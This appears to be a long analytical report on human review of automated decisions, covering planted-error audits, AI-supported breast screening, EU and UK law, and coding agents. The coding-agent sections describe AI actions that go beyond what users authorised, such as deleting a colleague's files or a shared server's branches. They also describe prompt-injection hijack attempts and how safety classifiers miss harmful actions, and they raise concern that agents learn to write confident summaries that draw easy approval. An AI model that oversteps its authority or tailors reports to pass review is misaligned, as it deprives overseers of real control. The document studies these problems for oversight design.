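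Planting errors makes errors more common, which should counter people's reluctance to report something they seldom see. It also reduces the reward needed to encourage careful checking. In the earlier example, where the software erred on 1 case in 1,000, the reward for each error caught had to be at least £1,000. If the bank also plants an error in 1 file in 50, about 1 file in 48 will contain an error, so a reward of £48 is enough. The bank also knows where it planted the errors, so it can tell who caught them.

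Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose an officer catches 44 of 50 planted errors, or 88%, and also finds 30 real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to spot, there were probably about 34 of them, and the officer missed about four. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 76% to 94%, so the officer could have missed between two and nine real errors.

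This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. After correcting for the number of missed threats in their sample, they found that about a third looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of threats added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those added to bags. If screeners learn to recognise the fakes, their scores will overstate how well they detect real threats.

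The study did not test whether planting threats helps screeners catch real ones. Planting them may also cause more false alarms by making screeners readier to report a threat. A bank using this method would have to keep planted errors from taking effect, for instance by removing each file as soon as the officer had dealt with it. The method works best where errors are rare and costly and the right answer is clear. It would be much less useful for choices like those in the farming trial, where there was no obvious error to plant.

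### Limiting the workload

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting errors in the work of AI agents to find out when supervisors are losing concentration. A supervisor who misses an error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also recommend compulsory breaks, moving people between tasks, having them do some of the work without AI, and sharing long or high-stakes jobs among several people. They do not say how long a session should last.

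The best limit probably depends on the task. In Mackworth's experiment, people missed more signals after the first half-hour, so short turns make sense for someone watching a live stream of decisions. An officer who reads files at their own pace may be able to work longer. The bank could find out by comparing how many planted errors officers catch at different times of day.

Suppose a bank's officers catch 85% of errors in their first two hours of review and 60% after that, and each hour's files contain two real errors. Tired officers then miss an extra half an error an hour on average. If an error costs £1,000, the bank loses an extra £500 an hour, much more than a break would cost. If an error costs £20, it loses an extra £10 an hour, and a break may not be worth the staff time.

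### Making errors cheaper

An organisation can also reduce the harm done by errors that nobody catches in time. Under the expected-cost rule, fewer cases then need review.

A bank that pays out a £10,000 loan in four monthly instalments might lose only £2,500 to a fraudster who never makes the first repayment. A £5 review is then worthwhile only if the officer is at least 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the software, compared with 0.05 if the bank pays out the loan all at once. But honest borrowers may have to wait months before they can buy a car.

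The option to reverse a decision helps only if someone notices the mistake, which is unlikely with a wrongful refusal. The timing of the human check also matters, because an agent that consults a person only after taking an irreversible action informs that person without giving them any control over it, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out.

An organisation can also introduce automation in stages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human involvement to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, then relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But a short record of success proves little when errors are expensive. An agent that errs on 1% of its actions has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without a mistake. If each error costs £10,000, its errors cost an average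 of £100 per action. A good record on small, reversible payments is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle large or unusual ones.

### Choosing which stage to automate

Designers also have to decide which stages of the work to automate. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and were less aware of what was happening. These problems were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

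A made-up example shows how to weigh routine performance against performance during failures. Suppose that when the software works properly, officers are 92% accurate with only a summary of the file and 96% accurate if the software also recommends a decision. When it fails, they are 80% accurate with only the summary and 50% accurate with the recommendation. The recommendations then reduce total errors as long as the software fails on fewer than about 12% of cases. If an error made during a failure does ten times as much harm as a routine one, the recommendations reduce total harm only if the software fails on fewer than about 1.3% of cases.

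The bank should therefore be more willing to leave the choice to its officers when failures are costly or frequent, provided the officers can judge the cases well. This is only a tendency, given Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about models of this kind. The experiments also predate today's language models, which can easily slip a recommendation into an analysis, as the agent did in the farming trial. To keep the choice with the analysts, a designer could have such an agent present both measures of productivity without recommending either.

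### Proposals for supervising AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approval by tired users as a sign of good work, and training then teaches agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful reading. This is plausible, but theirs is a position paper with no experiments of its own.

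Some of its proposals are versions of designs that others have tested, such as recording a view before seeing the AI's, or choosing when to see it. It also suggests asking supervisors what evidence would change their minds, but similar questions had no clear benefit over asking nothing in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. It further proposes that people regularly do the work without AI to stay in practice. The fall in adenoma detection among doctors in Poland is a reason to try this, but does not show that such practice would prevent a decline.

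Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the supervisors. Warning signs would include shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate, or fewer requests for information when the stakes rise. The second sign is a new idea that they have not tested. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without doing the job better. An officer who knows that quick approvals attract attention can leave a file open without reading it. They also suggest changes to the job, such as choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work and removing targets that reward speed.

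After struggling to check an AI's grades, the 12 participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues worked in groups of three to make paper mock-ups of a better interface. All four groups found ways to sort or group the answers so that they could concentrate on the important ones. Two groups removed the "accept" and "reject" buttons from individual tests, leaving a single button to finish the whole task, because deciding on every test drew them back into grading everything themselves. For the same reason, one group separated finding errors from correcting them. Others added reminders to take breaks or stop after a certain time, and a "Board of Shame" where graders could share strange answers. Nobody tested whether these designs helped people find more errors.

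Removing the "accept" button also moves the reviewer from being in the loop to being on the loop, because grades take effect unless someone objects. A test that nobody has read then looks the same as one that a grader has checked. That may be acceptable for hundreds of grades that students can appeal. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the agent should stop until a person explicitly verifies the action, which is safer for an irreversible payment.

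*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends judging oversight by how well people detect problems, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and how well the system recovers. Few of the designs in the table have evidence on all of these.

| Design | Where it fits best | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the advice | Reviewer about as accurate as the machine, and its mistakes are costly to copy | Reviewer may ignore good advice | Several trials; less copying of mistakes, but not always better results overall |
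| Delay the advice or show it on request | Cases the machine often gets wrong | Waiting time for delays; users find it more complex | Helped when the AI was wrong in the meal experiment, with no overall gain |
| Compulsory short list | Many possible answers, none disastrous to leave out | Sometimes rules out a right answer | Trials found higher accuracy |
| Planted errors | Rare, costly errors with a clear right answer | Time spent on fake cases, and possibly more false alarms | Airports use them to measure detection; effect on real errors uncertain |
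| Breaks and rotation | Long periods of watching for costly errors | Staff time | Vigilance experiments support short turns; best limits for AI review unknown |
| Staged or reversible actions | Costly errors that someone will notice in time | Delays for honest customers | Follows from the expected-cost rule |
| Automate the analysis and leave the choice to a person | Costly or frequent machine failures, and a person who can judge the case | Slower or less accurate routine work | Meta-analysis of 18 experiments, all before modern language models |
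| No "accept" button | Many cheap, reversible decisions | Unread cases go through | Untested paper mock-ups |

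## What happens when machines screen first and people see only the risky cases?

In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings when software decided which images needed a second radiologist. Some coding agents have replaced most human approvals with an automated check. In one developer's own test, the check stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did, but there is little good evidence on how much harm it prevents in ordinary use.

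In both examples, software directs human attention, much as in the review zone described earlier. In Sweden, a radiologist still read every image, even those that looked safe, whereas a coding agent usually carries out a safe-looking action without anyone seeing it first.

### Why two radiologists read each image

European breast cancer screening programmes generally use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) points out that this doubles the work, even though nearly all results are negative. In the UK, fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer, according to Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026).

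A false alarm puts a healthy woman through more tests and some anxious weeks, while a missed cancer grows until it causes symptoms or until the next screening, typically 18 months to two years later in Sweden. Doctors call a cancer found between a clear result and the next screening an *interval cancer*. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports estimates that a radiologist could have spotted 20–30% of them on the earlier mammogram, so even two readers miss many visible cancers.

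### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that software gave the images of each woman in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. When the software produced no score, two radiologists read the images.

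The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were told to reveal these marks only at the end of their own reading, a form of answering before seeing the advice. But they could see the risk score from the start, because the researchers wanted it to influence them. Knowing the score should make a radiologist more willing to recall a woman with a high-risk image and less willing to recall one with a low-risk image. Sorting the images by risk also counteracts some of the effect of cancer's rarity, since cancers are much more common among the high scores.

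Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read. This kept the better readers from reading mostly one group's images.

### What the trial found

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the last of the trial's main results, the interval cancers over two years, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

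| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost no increase in false alarms. They found one cancer for every 181 readings, compared with one for every 419 under double reading. The number of readings fell by 44%, but the trial didn't measure hours, so the time saved could be smaller if a reading with AI marks takes longer.

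The result for interval cancers is weaker than some reports suggest. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse than double reading, and set a 20% increase in interval cancers as the limit in advance. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI support stayed within the limit. But if AI support had no effect on interval cancers, a difference at least this large would appear in about four trials out of ten (*p* = 0.41). ecancer presents the 12% as a reduction that AI support caused, which the trial did not establish.

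The extra cancers found at screening may not all have been worth finding early. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Radiologists found 76 more in the AI group at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Double reading would probably have found many of the extra cancers at a later screening. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of very early cancer, which is reassuring, but among invasive cancers the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Results from the women's later screenings should show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding early.

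Every woman in the AI group got the risk score, the division of readings and the marks together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Practice may also have helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a smaller difference than in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software, though chance could also explain the change.

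Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found only 4–5% more cancers with one human reader plus AI, so a hospital with different software or a different procedure may not see MASAI's 29% increase. MASAI used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, and most of its radiologists had more than five years' screening experience.

### What the radiologists kept

At least one radiologist read every image, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. Leaving that decision to them probably avoided many false alarms. The software flagged 655 women as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall them unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%. Recalling all of them automatically would have brought in about 400 more women, most of them probably healthy, on top of the group's 772 false alarms.

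A low risk score does not rule out cancer either. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes 46 interval cancers from screening with a three-dimensional kind of mammogram. The AI had given 19 of them low-risk scores. Radiologists later reviewed those 19 mammograms and found no sign of cancer in 12. The other seven showed at least some sign, but radiologists had also passed them at the original screening, so the study is poor evidence that human readers catch cancers the software misses.

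The next step would be to let software clear the low-risk images without human review. Yao and Chae discuss a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues, who applied an AI model to 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had seen only the higher-risk ones, they would have done about 70% fewer readings and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

For 100,000 women, double reading takes 200,000 readings, so this would save about 140,000. If double reading finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, as it did in MASAI, about 14 of those 500 cancers would be missed, or one for every 10,000 readings saved. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what radiologists could do with the time and how many cancers the software would find that they now miss.

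Programmes should not settle this question from old images alone, because radiologists may read differently once software has removed the easy cases. In November 2026, the UK began a much larger trial, which will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It too has at least one radiologist read every image. According to Xinhua, the health service will change its procedure only if reading with AI support proves as safe and effective as the current method.

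### Approving commands and approving plans

A coding agent that asks permission before each action can prompt its user hundreds of times a day. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work.

The 97% doesn't prove that people were careless, because if 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The 39% doesn't measure caught dangers either, since people also reject a plan when they prefer a different design. Still, the gap suggests that people exercise judgement when the question is worth their time. They review a plan once, before the agent has done anything, and it concerns the result they want, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the job over one technical step.

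Other products also ask for approval less often, with each request covering more of the work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes one agent, Devin, that asks the user to approve its plan and later the finished code. Several others work inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, and interrupt the user only when they need access to something outside it. Approving only the plan can miss mistakes, because a sensible plan to "remove old files" doesn't list the files, and the agent can still pick the wrong ones.

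Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. An automated check therefore replaces some careful review, but it also replaces a lot of inattentive approval and covers some commands that nobody was approving.

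### The test with planted commands

To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check.

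| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the earlier evidence that attention fades when nothing happens. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest, which could explain some of the drop. Anthropic does not mention randomizing when the dangerous commands appeared.

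Keeping the testers as a second check behind auto mode would have achieved very little, because they blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. At their average rate they would have blocked about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no code to lose and might not have known which files mattered. A developer at work could well do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands each side blocked in this test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, partly fills that gap with an earlier evaluation, in which the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff. In the same evaluation, the check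 let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. These actions were less blatant than the planted commands, and with only 52 of them the true figure could be well above or below 17%.

### When people expect danger

People miss far fewer threats when they know to expect them. Alex Wauters, a software developer, published a timed browser game in which players approve or deny an AI agent's commands. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 of their decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players missed about a third of them, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86%.

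The players knew what to look for and met a threat every few commands, while each tester met only one in a whole session, without warning. Both differences should help the players detect threats, but the two groups also saw different commands, so the results don't show how much each difference mattered. The players' vigilance also led to false alarms, and they blocked a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time.

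Players also missed some kinds of threat far more often than others. They missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of those that read passwords or other files outside the agent's task. They missed "npm run analyze" most often, 65% of the time. This command looks routine, but it runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, which in the game sent data to an outside server. The script's text appeared just above the prompt. Wauters concludes that approving individual commands is a weak safeguard when other files determine what a command does.

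### How the automated check works

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check, and usually lets it edit files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those edits later. It sends most other actions, including system commands and web requests, to a separate AI model. This model first quickly classifies the action with a yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it evaluates it again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms.

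The model looks for more than twenty kinds of action, including deleting data beyond recovery, sending private data elsewhere, turning off security logs, and changing shared systems or other people's jobs. It must also decide whether the user authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code, and the agent tries to delete the copies on a shared server. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

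When an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and either looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program returns to manual approval. A stricter rule applies to sending code or secrets to an outside party, which the user can do only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves.

This fallback catches an agent that repeatedly attempts blocked actions. But it misses a dangerous action that the check wrongly classifies as safe, because the fallback counts only blocked actions.

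Anthropic therefore still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live production systems. *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's product manual, also recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Reviewing a handful of important changes a week is a different job from answering the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon, so this advice may still be sound even though people in the tester study caught so little.

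Suppose 1 production change in 1,000 would cause £1 million of damage, and auto mode misses 11% of those. The remaining expected loss averages £110 per change. A careful engineer who catches half of what the check missed saves £55 per change, which easily justifies ten minutes' reading. A reviewer who catches only 6 in 116, as the testers did, saves less than £6. The advice is good if the organisation makes time for careful review, though nobody has measured how much careful engineers would catch.

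### When the request leaves out the limits

The planted commands were clearly dangerous. Agents more often go wrong by taking an action that would be fine if the user had intended it and had the right to request it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three products' automated checks on such actions in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one task, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check approves.

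In the original runs, the checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the task's answer key allowed. They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. Stronger models from the same companies did not solve the problem. One of them reduced Claude Code's misses, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage. The product treats a refusal as a block, so it also blocked far more legitimate work.

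The main cause was missing information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had seen contained the rule that the action broke. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as deleting only the user's own files, and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
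|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the limits stated in the request, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were clearer and more complete than what most users would write. Even so, the result suggests that people's time is better spent stating limits at the start than approving commands. Only the user knows whose files the agent may delete, and writing that down once takes less effort than continually watching for mistakes.

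### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

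These figures can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who worked on live systems may have preferred manual approval because more could go wrong.

Comparing harm rates only among flagged sessions can also make one mode look safer when both are equally safe. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for automatic. Readers would need to know what share of sessions was flagged in each mode to rule this out, and Anthropic doesn't report it.

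Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when customers leave the agent running for longer, though outside firms did some of the testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks on the check, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through hidden instructions in the material they read, and none succeeded with auto mode on. Both firms tested deliberate attacks, so their results provide little evidence about honest misunderstandings like the one that led to the colleague's files being deleted.

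### Comparing the two cases

| | Breast screening | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| What software sorts by | How likely cancer is | Mainly how much harm an action could do, and whether the user authorised it |
| What people still do | Read every image and decide on every recall | Set the task, answer the agent's questions and take over after repeated blocks |
| Main evidence | Confirmed cancers over two years, in randomly assigned groups | Planted commands, and an AI model's ratings of flagged sessions |
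| Hardest errors to undo | Cancers that spread before anyone finds them | Leaked secrets and deletions without a backup |

The evidence on outcomes is much stronger for cancer screening than for coding agents. Biopsies and surgery confirmed the cancers, and the researchers used a regional cancer registry to find those that screening had missed. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial, and the software's maker did not run it. A company could gather similar evidence on coding agents by turning on auto mode for a random half of its willing customers and having outsiders check a random sample of sessions from both halves for harm, whether or not a safety system had flagged them. This would take months instead of years, because people notice a deleted database much sooner than a missed cancer.

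Auto mode takes more account of reversibility. It skips the check on ordinary edits because the user can restore the old version, and it is strictest about sending data outside the company because that can't be undone. This makes sense under the expected-cost rule because it saves attention for the most harmful errors. In screening, a missed cancer is grave on any image, so it makes sense to sort images by the probability of cancer instead. Reversibility still supports having a radiologist read the low-scoring images, because a woman with a clear result may not be tested again for two years.

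Neither check is fully independent of what it checks. The Swedish radiologists knew the software's score before they looked, so a misleadingly low score could have made them less suspicious. Auto mode has a protection that they lacked. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't sway the check towards approval. But in the versions that Yang and colleagues tested, each product's agent and check used models from the same company, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. Two such models may well misread a vague request in the same way, even when the check can't see the agent's explanation.

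## Does a legal duty of human review protect the people affected?

A legal duty of human review protects people mainly when the reviewer has information the machine lacks and the power to act on it. In American courts and child-welfare offices, some officials correct a machine's mistakes, while many others add mistakes of their own. European and British law gives rights to the people affected and powers to reviewers, but sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch.

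### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

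The right to human involvement under Article 22 therefore depends on the stakes of a decision but not on its uncertainty. A loan applicant who will almost certainly default has the same right as one whose file could support either decision.

The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule easily, because a company could have an employee sign each decision, or say that another company made it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with the second possibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down a woman after receiving a poor report on her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

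According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it, and the German court seriously doubted that German law provided one.

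The test depends on what happens to applicants, whatever the staff are called. This is sensible, but outcomes alone don't show how much staff relied on a score. If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants, its officers may be copying the score, or they may be checking each file carefully and finding the score nearly always right. The judgment also sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The EDPS, which says it is not offering a legal interpretation, recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and supervise it accordingly.

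Article 22 may yet change. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, but a draft from the member states appeared to drop the amendment, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights group. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. Talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

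### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in the decision, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what that person must be able to do. Article 14 covers two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, welfare benefits, exam marking, policing and the courts. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

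The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
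- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Apart from the rule on matches, Article 14 doesn't require a human in the loop. A person on the loop, who watches and can intervene, may be enough. A bank could therefore comply with Article 14 and still need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to refuse loans automatically.

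None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a month earlier the EU adopted an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending text, includes no change to the wording of Article 14.

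One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would tell companies in detail how to comply. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers have since updated.

Some people will wait much longer for protection because the amended Act covers a system already in use on the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduced credit-scoring software in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design could keep using it without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where other safety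 law gives equal protection.

The amendment also weakened a general training duty. Organisations must now "support the development" of their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 separately requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

### The British alternative

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* reproduces the new wording, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. A decision would probably still count as solely automated if an officer signed whatever the software proposed.

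The British definition is stricter about token reviewers than the word "solely" alone, but the decisions it covers face fewer restrictions. If no sensitive data is involved, an organisation can usually automate a significant decision without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, as long as it provides safeguards.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 | UK, Articles 22A–22C |
|---|---|---|---|
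| Applies to | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | High-risk AI systems | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| Basic rule | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed if people can oversee the system effectively | Usually allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data |
| When a person must act | When the affected person asks, if the exception is contract or consent | During use, to whatever extent the risks require | When the affected person asks |

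Both versions of the GDPR may allow software to make the first decision on an ordinary loan, with an officer involved only if the applicant objects. The protection then depends on whether the applicant knows enough to object and on what the officer does next.

### The case against relying on human review

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of those algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required the oversight to be meaningful. Green's argument against them is roughly as follows.

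1. These policies rely on people to prevent the harm that a flawed algorithm would do.
2. This works only if people can tell when the algorithm is wrong and correct it without adding as many errors of their own.
3. The evidence suggests that they can't. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations or training don't reliably help.
4. The duty therefore gives little real protection.
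5. It still reassures the public and officials, so governments adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have to fix or reject, and can blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.
6. The duty therefore legitimises flawed systems.

The third premise draws on experiments like those described earlier, including some by Green and Yiling Chen. Green and Chen asked ordinary people to predict which defendants would reoffend or miss a court date. People who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's.

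In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges were free to disagree with the score, and it required written warnings about the score's limitations. If judges can't tell when such a score is wrong, their freedom to disagree is a weak reason to allow its use.

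Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

### What review offers besides accuracy

One reply is that human review serves purposes besides accuracy. A person refused a loan or a benefit may want an explanation, a chance to give their side, and someone to answer for the decision. A reviewer can provide all three even if the number of errors stays the same. Green's fourth step would then not follow, because a duty that prevents few errors could still protect people's ability to challenge decisions.

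A right to contest can also reduce errors, because people are more likely to contest a decision that is wrong. For example, a bank's software might refuse 1,000 applicants, 40 of them wrongly. If officers spend six minutes on every file and notice half of the errors, they correct 20 in 100 hours. If they instead spend half an hour on each of the 60 refusals that applicants contest, and 24 of those are errors, they can correct up to 24 in 30 hours. In that case they would find errors in two files out of five instead of one in 50, and they would have new evidence from the applicants. An applicant whose credit file was merged with a stranger's, for instance, can say at once that a car listed in it belongs to someone else.

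The other 16 wrongly refused applicants get nothing. They may not know that software refused them, or may lack the time or confidence to object, and often such people most need a loan or a benefit. Contesting a decision also comes too late if the harm is irreversible. A family that wins an appeal against the removal of a child has still spent months apart.

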